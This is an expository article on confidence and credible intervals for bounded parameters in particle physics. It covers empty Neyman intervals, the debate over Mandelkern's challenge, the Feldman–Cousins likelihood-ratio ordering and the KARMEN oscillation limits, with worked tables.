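# Confidence intervals and objective Bayesian limits for parameters near a physical boundary

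## What do a confidence interval and a credible interval each guarantee?

Many quantities in science have a lowest possible value. For example, neither a mass nor the rate of a rare radioactive decay can be negative. But if the true value is at or near zero, noise can push a measurement below zero. The experimenter then has to state a range for the quantity even though the measured value is impossible.

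Statisticians have two main ways to compute such a range. A confidence interval, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s, comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least a stated share of repeated experiments, say 90%. A credible interval comes from Bayes' theorem and contains 90% of the probability that an analyst assigns to the unknown quantity after seeing the data. The two often nearly coincide far from a boundary but can differ greatly close to one. Particle physicists, whose searches mostly find no detectable signal, have argued about the choice for decades. Feldman and Cousins (1997), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, recount that unhappiness with Neyman-style upper limits led the Particle Data Group, which publishes the field's standard reference tables, to describe Bayesian procedures for two troublesome cases, both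 simple enough to work by hand.

### Two models

In the Gaussian model, an instrument returns a number x that scatters around the true value μ with a standard deviation of 1:

p(x | μ) = (1/√(2π)) exp(−(x − μ)²/2), with μ ≥ 0.

The restriction applies to μ, not x. Cousins (2025), in *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"*, gives the squared mass of the neutrino as the typical case and stresses that a negative x is not anomalous. When μ is tiny compared with the resolution, x is negative nearly half the time.

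In the counting model, a detector records n events. Some come from the signal, with unknown mean s, and some from background processes, whose mean b the experimenter knows. The total follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n | s) = (s + b)^n e^(−(s + b)) / n!, with s ≥ 0.

The obvious estimate of the signal is n − b, the count minus the background. If b = 3 and there is no signal, 42% of experiments record fewer than three events, which makes the estimate negative.

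### Neyman's construction

Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) treats the parameter, the quantity being estimated, as an unknown constant. His example was the thousandth decimal of π, which was unknown to him but not random, and he saw no sense in giving any possible value of it a probability other than zero or one. But the ends of an interval depend on the data, so they vary from one experiment to the next, and one can ask how often the interval contains the true value.

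Before taking any data, the experimenter chooses, for each possible value of μ, a set of outcomes that would have a 90% probability if that value were the true one. This set is the acceptance region for that μ. Once the experiment gives a result x₀, the confidence interval consists of all the values of μ whose acceptance regions contain x₀.

The interval's coverage, meaning the probability that it contains the true value, is 90%. The interval collects every μ whose acceptance region contains x₀, so it contains the true μ exactly when x₀ falls in the acceptance region for the true μ. Each region was chosen to contain x₀ with 90% probability when its μ is the true value. The result therefore holds whatever the true value is, and it requires no prior or large-sample approximation. Neyman also required every possible outcome to belong to at least one acceptance region. Near a boundary this condition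 can fail, and the interval is empty for any outcome that belongs to no region.

We can still choose which outcomes go into a region, and different choices give different kinds of interval. For a 90% upper limit in the Gaussian model, we leave out the lowest 10% of outcomes and keep x ≥ μ − 1.28. We leave out the low outcomes because an upper limit has to rule out large values of μ, and small values of x are evidence against a large μ. The interval for a result x₀ then contains every μ up to x₀ + 1.28. For a central interval, we leave out 5% at each end, which gives x₀ ± 1.64. An experiment that measures x₀ = 3 can therefore report an upper limit of 4.28 or an interval from 1.36 to 4.64, and both procedures have 90% coverage. Neyman thought one-sided limits suited problems where only one direction matters, such as a buyer who wants to know the largest share of defective goods a batch might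 contain. Feldman and Cousins note that the choice is free as long as the data do not influence it.

Counts bring a complication. Because n is a whole number, the probabilities of the outcomes come in lumps, and usually no set of them adds up to exactly 90%. By a convention dating from the 1930s, one adds outcomes until the total reaches 90% or more. Here is what that does to the 90% upper limit when there is no background:

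| True s | Acceptance region | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | every n | 100% |
| 3 | n ≥ 1 | 95.0% |
| 4 | n ≥ 2 | 90.8% |
| 5 | n ≥ 2 | 96.0% |
| 6 | n ≥ 3 | 93.8% |

At s = 3, n = 0 has a probability of 5%, and n = 0 and n = 1 together have a probability of 20%. A 90% limit can leave out at most 10%, so the region stays at n ≥ 1 and coverage is 95%, above the stated 90%. As s grows, coverage rises until the region can leave out another outcome, then drops to 90% and starts rising again.

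Adding an artificial random number to the count can give exactly 90% coverage. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, advises against this because it adds nothing of value to the description of the measurement. It would also let two experimenters with identical counts publish different limits. Without it, the excess coverage remains. Feldman and Cousins call this unfortunate because intervals that cover too often are too weak at rejecting false values, and anyone who wants more than 90% coverage can choose a higher confidence level.

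### Credible intervals

The Bayesian route treats probability as a degree of belief, which can attach to a constant of nature as well as to the result of an experiment. It needs a prior π(μ), which spreads belief over the possible values before the measurement. The data enter through the likelihood L(μ), which is p(x₀ | μ) with the observed x₀ put in and μ left to vary. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

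p(μ | x₀) = L(μ) π(μ) / ∫ L(μ′) π(μ′) dμ′.

A 90% credible interval is any range that holds 90% of the posterior probability. The 90% upper limit is the value at which the probability accumulated from the boundary upward reaches 0.9. If the prior gives no weight to negative values, neither does the posterior, so the interval contains only possible values and is never empty.

A credible interval requires a prior. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, points out that the likelihood is not a probability density in the parameter and that the area under it has no meaning by itself. Only after the likelihood is multiplied by a prior can it be meaningfully integrated over the parameter. A common choice is a flat prior, which is the same for every allowed value, but other priors also have a claim to be neutral.

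Neyman knew of this approach but rejected it, arguing that parameters are seldom random variables and that even when they are, their distribution is usually unknown. Replacing that distribution with a constant gives a number that need not match any frequency. He accepted that the practice was justified within the rival theory of probability of the physicist Harold Jeffreys, who communicated Neyman's paper for publication. He likened competing theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

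### Two different probability statements

Written side by side, the two guarantees look deceptively alike:

- Confidence: P(the interval computed from x contains μ | μ) ≥ 0.9, for every allowed μ.
- Credibility: P(μ lies between a and b | x₀) = 0.9, for the data actually observed.

In the confidence statement, μ is fixed and x varies over all the results the experiment might have given. In the credibility statement, x₀ is fixed, so a and b are fixed numbers, and the probability describes uncertainty about μ.

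Suppose a calculation gives 90% confidence limits of 1 and 2. Neyman asked whether the true value then has a 90% probability of lying between them, and answered "obviously in the negative", because the value either lies there or does not. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank wins in the long run but cannot tell from where the ball stopped how the gamblers had bet. The long run can include different experiments. A statistician who handles a thousand unrelated problems at the 99% level will be right in about 990 of them.

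An example in Cousins's lectures shows the error in treating the probability of a result given a theory as the probability of the theory given the result. A theory predicts a mean of 3.0 signal events in a search with no background, and the search finds none. The probability of finding none is 5% if the theory is true and 100% if it is false. The probability that the theory is true, given this result, also depends on how probable it was beforehand. By Bayes' theorem, that probability is 83% for someone who was 99% sure of the theory before the search, about 5% for someone who gave it even odds, and 0.05% for someone who gave it one chance in a hundred. All three would report the same 95% confidence limit on the mean signal, s < 3.00, which just excludes the prediction.

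The word "confidence" makes it easy to mistake the confidence level for the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, and Cousins would prefer the name "coverage interval". In Porter's view, a frequentist interval only describes a measurement, and any conclusion about the true value is a further step, best expressed as a degree of belief. Cousins objects to reserving the word "inference" for that further step, because statisticians routinely apply it to frequentist methods, but he does not dispute that assigning probabilities to the true value requires a Bayesian approach.

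A 90% credible interval has a 90% probability of containing the parameter, given the data and if you accept the prior. This is the probability most people want to know. It doesn't guarantee how often the method's intervals will contain any particular true value. However, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* that the coverage of 90% credible intervals is 90% when averaged over true values weighted by the prior. They consider this result academic for a flat prior extending to infinity, because very large signals dominate the average, while experimenters care about small ones.

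### Where the methods agree

In some cases the two kinds of interval are numerically the same. For a Gaussian measurement with no boundary and a flat prior on μ, the posterior is a Gaussian of unit width centred on x₀, because the formula contains x and μ only through (x − μ)². 90% of the posterior lies below x₀ + 1.28, which is also Neyman's upper limit. The central intervals match as well.

Suppose a search with no background finds no events. Neyman's construction keeps every signal mean s for which the probability of seeing no events, e^(−s), is above 10%, so the upper limit is s = ln 10 = 2.30. With a flat prior, the posterior density is also e^(−s), and the probability that s is below u is 1 − e^(−u). Setting this probability to 0.9 gives the same limit, u = ln 10.

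The match holds for every count, not just zero, because of an identity that Heinrich and colleagues use:

∫₀ᵘ e^(−s) s^n / n! ds = 1 − Σ e^(−u) u^k / k!, with the sum running from k = 0 to n.

The left side is the posterior probability that the signal is below u. The sum on the right is the probability of n or fewer events when the signal equals u. A Bayesian sets the left side to 0.9, a frequentist sets the sum to 0.1, and both get the same u.

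The agreement between the upper limits is mostly a coincidence, and it does not extend to lower limits. For three observed events and no background, the table in the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026) gives a 90% lower confidence limit of 1.10, whereas the flat prior gives a lower credible limit of 1.74.

The match also fails when there is a background or a boundary. In the table below, the counting model has b = 3, and the credible limits use a flat prior on the allowed values.

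| Result | 90% upper confidence limit | 90% upper credible limit |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| n = 3 | 3.68 | 4.36 |
| n = 1 | 0.89 | 2.84 |
| x₀ = 3 | 4.28 | 4.28 |
| x₀ = 0 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| x₀ = −1 | 0.28 | 1.15 |

When the result is high, the boundary has little effect and the columns agree to two decimals. At low results they differ, because the posterior must add up to one over the allowed values alone. The probability that would have fallen below zero goes to the values above it, which raises the credible limit. The confidence limit is not rescaled in this way. It is x₀ + 1.28 in the Gaussian model and the no-background limit minus 3 in the counting model, so it keeps falling as the data fall and eventually drops below zero.

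## Why can a valid confidence interval be empty, and is the model to blame?

The interval contains no allowed values when its upper limit is below zero. In the Gaussian model the standard 90% upper limit is x + 1.28, so x = −1.8 gives a limit of −0.52 and an empty interval. Feldman and Cousins use this example and a counting example, a search with three expected background events and none observed. The 90% upper limit on the mean total count is 2.30. Subtracting the background gives a signal limit of −0.70, which Zech lists for the standard classical method in *Confronting classical and Bayesian confidence limits to examples*.

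The acceptance region for μ = 0 extends the lowest, down to −1.28. A result of −1.8 therefore lies outside every acceptance region, and Neyman's construction, correctly applied, rejects every allowed value of μ, leaving the interval empty.

The procedure still has 90% coverage. A 90% limit has to miss the true value in 10% of experiments, and when the true value is zero, the limit can only miss it by falling below zero. All the misses at μ = 0 are therefore empty intervals. As μ grows, empty intervals become rarer and ordinary misses, in which the interval stops short of μ, take their place:

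| True μ | Interval is empty | Interval is not empty but misses μ | Interval contains μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 9.95% | 90% |

In the counting model with b = 3, only n = 0 gives an empty interval. With no signal, n = 0 occurs in e^(−3), or 5%, of experiments, so coverage at s = 0 is 95%.

An experimenter who gets an empty interval knows that it misses the true value. Feldman and Cousins point out that the experimenter can publish it anyway and the full set of intervals will still have the right coverage, but they find this "not very comforting".

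### Very short intervals

Nearly empty intervals are arguably worse than empty ones, because a reader who sees only the limit has no warning of the problem. With an instrument whose standard deviation is 1, a result of x = −1.2 gives an upper limit of 0.08. At x = −1.27 the limit is 0.01, and at x = −1.29 there is no interval at all. A second instrument that is ten times as precise and records exactly zero gives a limit of 0.13, so the less precise instrument appears to constrain the parameter more tightly.

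The physicist Mark Mandelkern and Jonas Schultz criticized this in *The Statistical Analysis of Gaussian and Poisson Signals Near Physical Boundaries* (1999). They accept that an interval should shrink somewhat near a boundary, because knowing that μ cannot be negative is extra information. But they object to an interval so short that it would be wrong for most possible true values. They write, "One cannot accurately estimate a parameter by making an extremely improbable observation."

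Central intervals can also be empty. At x = −1, the central 68% interval runs from −1.99 to −0.01, so it contains no allowed value. If μ = 0, about 16% of such intervals are empty. The analyst ignores the boundary during the calculation and cuts the interval at zero afterwards, a method that *Likelihood-Based Confidence Curves for Bounded Parameters* (Reiersrud, Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues, 2026) calls naive. The paper's 100,000 simulated measurements at μ = 0.5 nevertheless confirm that the method has the right coverage at every confidence level. The paper also lists a 2026 analysis by the BESIII collaboration, which runs a particle detector in Beijing, among recent uses of the method.

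### Mandelkern's challenge

Mandelkern (2002) then took the problem to statisticians in *Setting confidence intervals for bounded parameters*, which compared the available methods on the Gaussian and counting models. He found that they give substantially different intervals when an improbable observation puts the estimate beyond the boundary. *Statistical Science* published the article with five comments and his rejoinder. In *Setting Confidence Intervals for Bounded Parameters: Comment*, van Dyk (2002) thought that the article's final question summed up the difficulty. Mandelkern had asked whether it is reasonable for improbable data to give a tighter interval than the most probable data.

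Mandelkern also wanted a method that is general, makes intuitive sense, works without prior information and does not rest on arbitrary or subjective principles. It should give equivalent answers however one expresses the parameter, so that an interval of 1 to 4 for a squared mass becomes 1 to 2 for the mass.

The statisticians quibbled with all of these. Michael Woodroofe and Tonglin Zhang remarked that statisticians had long sought a method of the first kind without reaching a consensus. They agreed that methods that do without prior information are needed, but saw no reason to forbid such information when it exists. They also noted that the last requirement rules out many intuitive ways of choosing the best interval, such as taking the shortest one with the right coverage. The shortest interval for a squared mass does not generally turn into the shortest interval for the mass. Van Dyk defended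 Bayesian methods against the charge of subjectivity. He argued that the probability calculus behind them is not arbitrary and that every method requires a subjective choice of model for the data.

### Does an empty interval show that the model is wrong?

Van Dyk answers yes to Mandelkern's question, as long as the model plausibly describes how the data arise. A low count makes a low mean credible, and a low mean has less Poisson scatter, so the interval ought to be short. He adds that an interval's length depends on the scale used for the signal. On a logarithmic scale, the same intervals are infinitely long until the count is high enough to exclude a signal of zero.

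He thinks an empty interval is different because it means that the data are improbable for every allowed value of the parameter. From this he concludes that the model does not adequately represent what the experiment is about. A new formula for computing intervals under the same model cannot fix that, so he regards the search for such formulas as misguided.

An empty interval can be weak evidence against the model. In the Gaussian model, a result of −1.8 or lower has a probability of 3.6% when μ = 0, and counting no events when b = 3 has a probability of 5% when there is no signal. Few scientists would discard a model over a one-in-twenty result, particularly in a field that runs many searches. Whether the interval is empty also depends on the confidence level. At 99%, the same two results give positive upper limits of 0.53 and 1.61. A result of x = −5 would be much stronger evidence, because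 the probability of a result that low or lower is at most about 3 in ten million, but we can see that from x without computing an interval.

Van Dyk relies more on how often the problem occurs. He takes his numbers from KARMEN 2, a neutrino experiment in which physicists expected 2.88 background events and at first saw no events. The standard 95% interval for the signal runs from 0 to 0.81. If the true signal mean were 1.25, the probability of seeing no events would be only 1.6%, so such short intervals should be rare. He doubts that they are, because physicists held two workshops on confidence limits in early 2000, at CERN and Fermilab.

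However, the 1.6% assumes there is a signal. Without one, the probability of seeing no events is 5.6%, and many searches look for effects that may not exist. Suppose twenty experiments all have μ = 0 and a correct Gaussian model. On average two of them will get an empty 90% interval, and there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Five or more would be suspicious, since the probability of that is 4%. We cannot infer from workshop attendance whether empty intervals in physics were more common than chance predicts, because people hold workshops about the problem cases. Van Dyk wondered whether anyone had systematically counted how often major experiments get unsatisfactory intervals, and said that someone should.

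Van Dyk also sketched a more flexible model for counting experiments, in which the mean count is a(μ + β), where μ is the signal mean, β is an uncertain background, and a is the share of events that the detector records. The published uncertainty on KARMEN's background was 0.13. Lowering the background by twice that amount, to 2.62, raises the probability of recording no events from 5.6% to only 7.3%, and van Dyk accepts that errors in the background may matter little. Lost events could matter much more. If the detector recorded only half of all events, the probability of seeing none would be 24% without a signal, and the upper end of the 95% interval would rise from 0.81 to 4.50.

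An empty interval does not show that the model is wrong, though van Dyk is right that a wrong model can cause serious errors. Cousins notes that particle physicists put enormous effort into building and validating their models, and that they normally estimate parameters assuming the model is true. If the validation is good, an unlucky fluctuation may well be the better explanation for an empty interval.

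Econometricians have a similar dispute. Jörg Stoye's *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) concerns parameters that the data can only place between two bounds. A confidence interval for such a parameter can be empty if the estimated lower bound is far above the estimated upper one. One can present an empty interval as a built-in test of the model, but Stoye worries more that a wrong model can produce a short interval that looks precise. A separate test of the model does not help in his setting, because the best one available is equivalent to checking whether the interval is empty. In the Gaussian example, x = −1.2 would pass such a test and give a limit of 0.08.

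Fyodor Tkachov makes much the same complaint in *Optimal confidence intervals for bounded parameters* (2009). He thinks that when the estimate is far below zero, physicists should worry about their model of the experiment and not "celebrate tight bounds". Feldman and Cousins prefer to keep the test of fit separate from the calculation of the interval, and see it as a merit of their method that it largely does so.

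### Coverage, length and error

George Casella, another commentator, defended the standard interval. It has the coverage it was designed to have, and he thought those who find its answers unsatisfactory should use a richer model. He also proposed a Bayesian limit calibrated to have good coverage.

Porter (2025) makes a similar argument in *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins on Confidence intervals for the Poisson*. He treats intervals as descriptions of the data, so he is happy to report a measurement as −2 ± 1 even when he knows that the true value is positive. A reader can infer from this report that the true value is probably not much larger than zero.

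In his longer paper, Porter adds that cutting the estimate off at zero loses information, because a reader given only the zero cannot recover the negative value of n − b. The cut also biases averages. If μ = 0, the results of many Gaussian experiments average to zero, but the average rises to 0.40 if each experimenter replaces negative results with zero.

This is a good argument for publishing x, and Cousins agrees that experimenters should do so. It is less convincing as a defence of upper limits. Cousins expects people who want a limit to look only at the allowed part of the interval and use its top end. When no allowed part remains, they face the same problem that led physicists in the 1980s to resort to Bayesian intervals. Casella's point about coverage does not help them, because coverage describes the whole run of experiments and they can already see that this interval has missed the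 true value.

Larry Wasserman's comment explained why a very short interval doesn't necessarily mean a very precise measurement. He distinguished the interval's length from the estimator's risk, which is its average error over repeated experiments. Suppose we estimate μ by x, or by zero if x is negative. The root-mean-square error is 0.71 when μ = 0, 0.87 when μ = 1, and close to 1 when μ is large. These figures are the same whether the experiment records −1.2 or 3. A limit of 0.08 therefore doesn't mean that the experiment measured μ to within 0.08.

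This distinction is useful, but physicists also use limits to rule out theories. A 90% limit of 0.08 excludes a theory that predicts μ = 0.5, however large the estimator's risk is.

### Gleser's likelihood argument

Leon Jay Gleser questioned the intuition behind the challenge. He showed that the likelihood itself concentrates at zero as x falls. In the Gaussian model, dividing the likelihood at μ by the likelihood at zero gives

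L(μ)/L(0) = exp(xμ − μ²/2), for μ ≥ 0.

When x is negative, both terms in the exponent are negative, and the ratio falls faster with μ the further x is below zero. The table shows the ratio at μ = 1 beside the two kinds of 90% upper limit, with a flat prior for the credible one:

| x | L(1)/L(0) | Credible limit | Confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
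| −1.8 | 0.10 | 0.89 | none |
| −3 | 0.03 | 0.64 | none |
| −5 | 0.004 | 0.43 | none |

Anyone who accepts the model should therefore become more certain that μ is small as x becomes more negative. The credible limit also keeps falling, to roughly 2.30/|x| for very negative x. This weakens Mandelkern's complaint, because tighter intervals from less probable data are not peculiar to Neyman's construction.

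It doesn't justify the particular lengths of the standard intervals, though. At x = −1 the confidence limit is about a quarter of the credible limit, and at x = −1.8 the confidence interval is empty. The likelihood ratio also compares allowed values of μ only with one another. At x = −5 the data are very improbable if μ = 0 and even more improbable if μ = 1. The ratio correctly favours μ = 0, but an analyst who looks only at the ratio will not notice how badly μ = 0 fits the data.

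### When the spread is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the experimenter knows the standard deviation. Woodroofe and Zhang found that if it has to be estimated from the data, the Bayesian upper limit rises again when x is very negative. The journal printed a correction to their comment in its next issue, but a short calculation confirms the effect.

Take five measurements with mean x, and use the estimated standard error of that mean as the unit. Give μ a flat prior over the allowed values and give the unknown standard deviation σ the usual prior, proportional to 1/σ. Averaging over σ leaves a posterior with the shape of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, cut off at zero:

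p(μ | data) ∝ [1 + (μ − x)²/4]^(−5/2), for μ ≥ 0.

Its tail falls much more slowly than a Gaussian tail, which changes the 90% upper limits considerably:

| x | Credible limit, spread known | Credible limit, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 2.71 |
| 0 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| −2 | 0.84 | 2.41 |
| −3 | 0.64 | 2.95 |
| −5 | 0.43 | 4.28 |

A mean that lies five estimated standard errors below zero suggests that the five measurements agreed too closely by chance and that the true spread is larger than it looks. If the spread is larger, μ could also be further above zero. For very negative x, the limit grows as about 0.78|x|.

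Mandelkern wanted this behaviour, and it comes from a richer model, as Casella recommended. But the improvement depends on the spread being quite uncertain. With hundreds of measurements, or a well-calibrated instrument, the limit keeps falling until x is extremely negative. The richer model also doesn't stop the standard confidence interval from being empty. For five measurements, the standard limit becomes x + 1.53 in the same units, which still gives an empty interval in 10% of experiments when μ = 0.

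### Changing the model after seeing the data

Mandelkern had already warned that experimenters who discard data or change the model after seeing the results can bias the answer. Suppose that there is no signal (μ = 0) and the model is correct, but everyone who gets an empty 90% interval looks for a fault, finds a plausible one and drops the result. The remaining results average 0.20, and someone who combined a hundred of them would quote 0.20 ± 0.10, two standard deviations above the true value.

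Van Dyk agreed with this warning in his comment, but added that keeping an inadequate model also biases the results, by an amount that is hard to quantify. He wanted physicists to learn from a bad fit and build a better model for future experiments. This largely meets Mandelkern's objection, since the next experiment can choose its model before it takes any data. It doesn't help much if a physicist has just measured −1.8 and has to publish a limit. Allowing for an uncertain spread or an imperfect detector from the start would also avoid the bias, but it would widen the intervals even for experiments that had nothing wrong with them.

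## Does the Feldman–Cousins construction solve the problem?

Experimenters can also go wrong by choosing the kind of interval after seeing the result, even if their model is correct. Feldman and Cousins call this flip-flopping. They imagine a Physicist X whose measurements follow the Gaussian model. X publishes the standard 90% upper limit if the result is below 3 and the standard 90% central interval if it is above 3. X also cautiously treats a negative result as zero when computing the limit. According to *Open statistical issues in particle physics* (2008), many real physicists would similarly quote an upper limit unless the observation was more than three standard deviations above the expected background.

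Suppose the true value is 2. X's upper limit, x + 1.28, is at least 2 if x is at least 0.72. X's central interval starts at x − 1.64, which is at most 2 if x is at most 3.64. So X's interval contains the true value when x is between 0.72 and 3.64, which happens only 85% of the time. X misses 10% of the time because x is too low, as with an upper limit, and another 5% because x is too high, as with a central interval. Coverage is 85% for every true value from 1.36 to 4.28. X's caution about negative results raises coverage near zero but not in this range.

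X could avoid this by choosing the kind of interval before taking data. But if X chose an upper limit, X could not report a two-sided interval for a clear signal, and if X chose a central interval, X might get an empty one. Feldman and Cousins wanted a single procedure that gives an upper limit for a weak result and a two-sided interval for a strong one, with the right coverage throughout.

### Ranking outcomes by likelihood ratio

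Feldman and Cousins keep Neyman's construction but rank the outcomes by a ratio of likelihoods, which in the counting model is

R(n) = P(n | s) / P(n | s_best), with s_best = max(0, n − b).

Here s_best is the allowed signal that makes the count n most probable. When n is below b, it is zero. For each s, the analyst adds outcomes in order of decreasing R until their total probability reaches 90%. This is their calculation for b = 3 and s = 0.5, with the outcomes in order of entry and a running total of their probabilities:

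| Order of entry | n | P(n given s = 0.5) | s_best | P(n given s_best) | R | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18.9% | 1 | 19.5% | 0.966 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 21.6% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.963 | 40.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 18.5% | 0 | 22.4% | 0.826 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 13.2% | 2 | 17.5% | 0.753 | 72.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.6% | 0 | 14.9% | 0.708 | 82.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0.607 | 85.8% |
| 7 | 6 | 7.7% | 3 | 16.1% | 0.480 | 93.5% |
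| 8 | 7 | 3.9% | 4 | 14.9% | 0.259 | not needed |

The first six outcomes have a total probability of 85.8%, so n = 6 must be included, which brings the total to 93.5%. The acceptance region is n = 0 to 6.

A count of zero enters the acceptance region before a count of six, although it is less than half as probable. Zero events are improbable if s = 0.5, but they are not much more probable under any other allowed signal, so they are weak evidence against s = 0.5. Ranking by probability alone would leave out zero, because n = 1 to 6 would already reach 90%. The standard regions for upper limits and central intervals also leave it out.

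The rule also guarantees that no interval is empty. R is never more than 1, and for every outcome it equals 1 when s is that outcome's s_best. The outcome then ranks first for inclusion in the acceptance region for that s, so it belongs to at least one region, as Neyman required. Feldman and Cousins did not know of anyone who had used this ordering to report scientific results, but they added a note in proof that the standard theory of likelihood-ratio tests implies it.

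With b = 3, the 90% upper limits compare as follows, again with a flat prior for the credible limits:

| Events seen | Standard limit | Feldman–Cousins limit | Credible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.08 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.88 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 3.04 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 4.42 | 4.36 |

The Feldman–Cousins interval still starts at zero for five events, but for six it runs from 0.15 to 8.47.

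Because counts are whole numbers, the upper limit for a fixed count sometimes rises slightly as the expected background rises. Feldman and Cousins lengthen some intervals to prevent this. For an expected background of b = 3 and no observed events, the ordering rule alone gives an upper limit of 0.95, and the lengthening raises it to 1.08.

### From an upper limit to a two-sided interval

In the Gaussian model, the best allowed value is μ_best = max(0, x), and the ratio becomes

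R(x) = exp(−(x − μ)²/2) if x ≥ 0,

R(x) = exp(xμ − μ²/2) if x < 0.

The second line is the likelihood ratio that Gleser used. The acceptance region for μ runs from x₁ to x₂, chosen so that R is the same at both ends and the region has a probability of 90%. If μ is at least 1.64, both ends are at or above zero and the region is μ ± 1.64, the same as for a central interval. Closer to the boundary, the region shifts downward. For μ = 1 it runs from −0.73 to 2.57, whereas the central region runs from −0.64 to 2.64. For μ = 0, R = 1 for every negative x, so the region contains every x up to 1.28.

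The interval therefore includes zero whenever x is 1.28 or less. Above that, it automatically becomes two-sided:

| x | Standard upper limit | Standard central interval | Feldman–Cousins interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | none | none | 0 to 0.26 |
| −1.8 | none | none | 0 to 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 0 | 1.28 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 0 to 2.64 | 0 to 2.64 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 0.36 to 3.64 | 0.58 to 3.64 |
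| 3 | 4.28 | 1.36 to 4.64 | 1.37 to 4.64 |

At x = 0 the limit is 1.64, the standard 95% limit, rather than 1.28. Feldman and Cousins describe this weaker limit as a necessary consequence of repairing the undercoverage. An experimenter who would have published an upper limit whatever the result could legitimately quote 1.28. The extra 0.36 comes from allowing for a two-sided interval, which seems a fair trade-off in a search that might find something.

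Some physicists may also dislike how early the interval becomes two-sided. With no signal, x is above 1.28 in 10% of experiments, and each of these gives an interval that excludes zero. Feldman and Cousins reply that a 90% interval that excludes zero does not oblige anyone to claim a discovery. An experimenter who finds the lower end embarrassing can also extend the interval down to zero, since lengthening an interval never reduces coverage. But the method prevents flip-flopping only if the experimenter would have used it for every possible result. Switching to it after getting an empty standard interval would also be flip-flopping.

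### Testing the fit separately

With standard upper limits, an empty interval acts as an unintended test of fit, and the confidence level determines how strict the test is. Feldman and Cousins think this link between confidence level and goodness of fit is the main reason physicists are dissatisfied with the standard intervals.

The Feldman–Cousins method always gives an interval, so the experimenter can test the model's fit separately, with any threshold. For x = −2, the 90% interval runs from 0 to 0.40, and the probability of a result that low or lower is 2.3% if μ = 0. An experimenter with a 1% threshold would keep the model and publish the interval. In the counting model with b = 3, a single event gives an interval from 0 to 1.88. This result is not unusual, since one event or fewer has a probability of 20% without a signal. Feldman and Cousins italicize an interval in their published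 tables if the corresponding probability is below 1%.

This separates the two levels, but the length of the interval still depends on how badly the data fit. As x falls from 0 to −3, the upper limit falls from 1.64 to 0.26. A faulty instrument can therefore produce a limit that looks precise. If μ = 1 and the instrument reads one standard deviation too low, coverage falls from 90% to 76%, and a test of fit with a 1% threshold catches the fault only 1% of the time.

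### KARMEN's lucky limit

KARMEN, whose zero count van Dyk used in his argument about the model, became the standard example of a problem the Feldman–Cousins method had not solved. The experiment, at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, looked for muon antineutrinos turning into electron antineutrinos, an effect for which the LSND experiment at Los Alamos had reported evidence. In *The Search for Neutrino Oscillations numubar->nuebar with KARMEN*, Eitel and Zeitnitz (1998) applied the Feldman–Cousins method to the zero count, with 2.88 background events expected, and got a 90% upper limit of 1.07 signal events. The strength of the effect depends on a mixing parameter between 0 and 1. If the parameter were 1 and the neutrino masses differed enough, they would have expected 811 events. Dividing 1.07 by 811 gave an upper limit of 0.0013 on the parameter, which ruled out almost all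 of the region LSND favoured.

An experiment that expects no background and sees no events gets a limit of 2.44 signal events from the same method. KARMEN also saw no events, but its limit is less than half as large because it expected background that did not appear. The likelihood ratio for a count of zero is e^(−s) whatever the background. But background makes a count of zero less likely, so the other counts reach a total probability of 90% without it at a smaller s.

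*Setting Confidence Belts* calls the method a significant improvement but objects to this result. If a detector records no events, there were no signal events and no background events. The paper argues that the absence of background is interesting but irrelevant to whether there was a signal, and that the 90% limit should therefore be near 2.3 whatever the expected background. Astone and Pizzella, in *Upper Limits in the Case That Zero Events are Observed*, object similarly from a Bayesian position and note that the Bayesian limit does not depend on the background in this case.

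KARMEN kept taking data for three more years. Its limits on the mixing parameter, in thousandths, were:

| Data up to | Background expected | Events seen | 90% upper limit | Mean limit expected without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1998 | 2.9 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| February 1999 | 7.8 | 8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| March 2001 | 15.8 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The final data set came from more than three times as much beam as the first, yet its limit was weaker. Eitel and Zeitnitz had warned in 1998 that this could happen and called it unavoidable with so few events. The later analyses also used the energy and timing of each event, and the event selection changed slightly, so the rows are not exactly comparable. But the last column shows that the extra data improved the limit expected without a signal by a factor of more than three.

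In *Search for neutrino oscillations with KARMEN*, Jannakos reported the 1999 result and defended the earlier one. He argued that anyone who accepts the method must not dismiss the "lucky" limit as untrustworthy, because that would reduce the method to absurdity. He is right that the 1998 limit was valid and that the method's coverage includes lucky results. But if the method requires us to trust a limit four times tighter than the experiment was expected to set, critics may take that as a reason to reject the method.

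KARMEN's later analyses also show how much work the method takes outside the two simple models. The unknowns were the mixing parameter and the difference between two squared neutrino masses, and no table gives the acceptance regions for them. Jannakos divided the possible values into a grid of 6,480 points and simulated 8,000 experiments at each one to find which likelihood ratios to accept. Feldman and Cousins had tested the common shortcut, a single likelihood cutoff for the whole grid, on a simplified experiment of this kind and found that its coverage ranged from about 76% to 94%.

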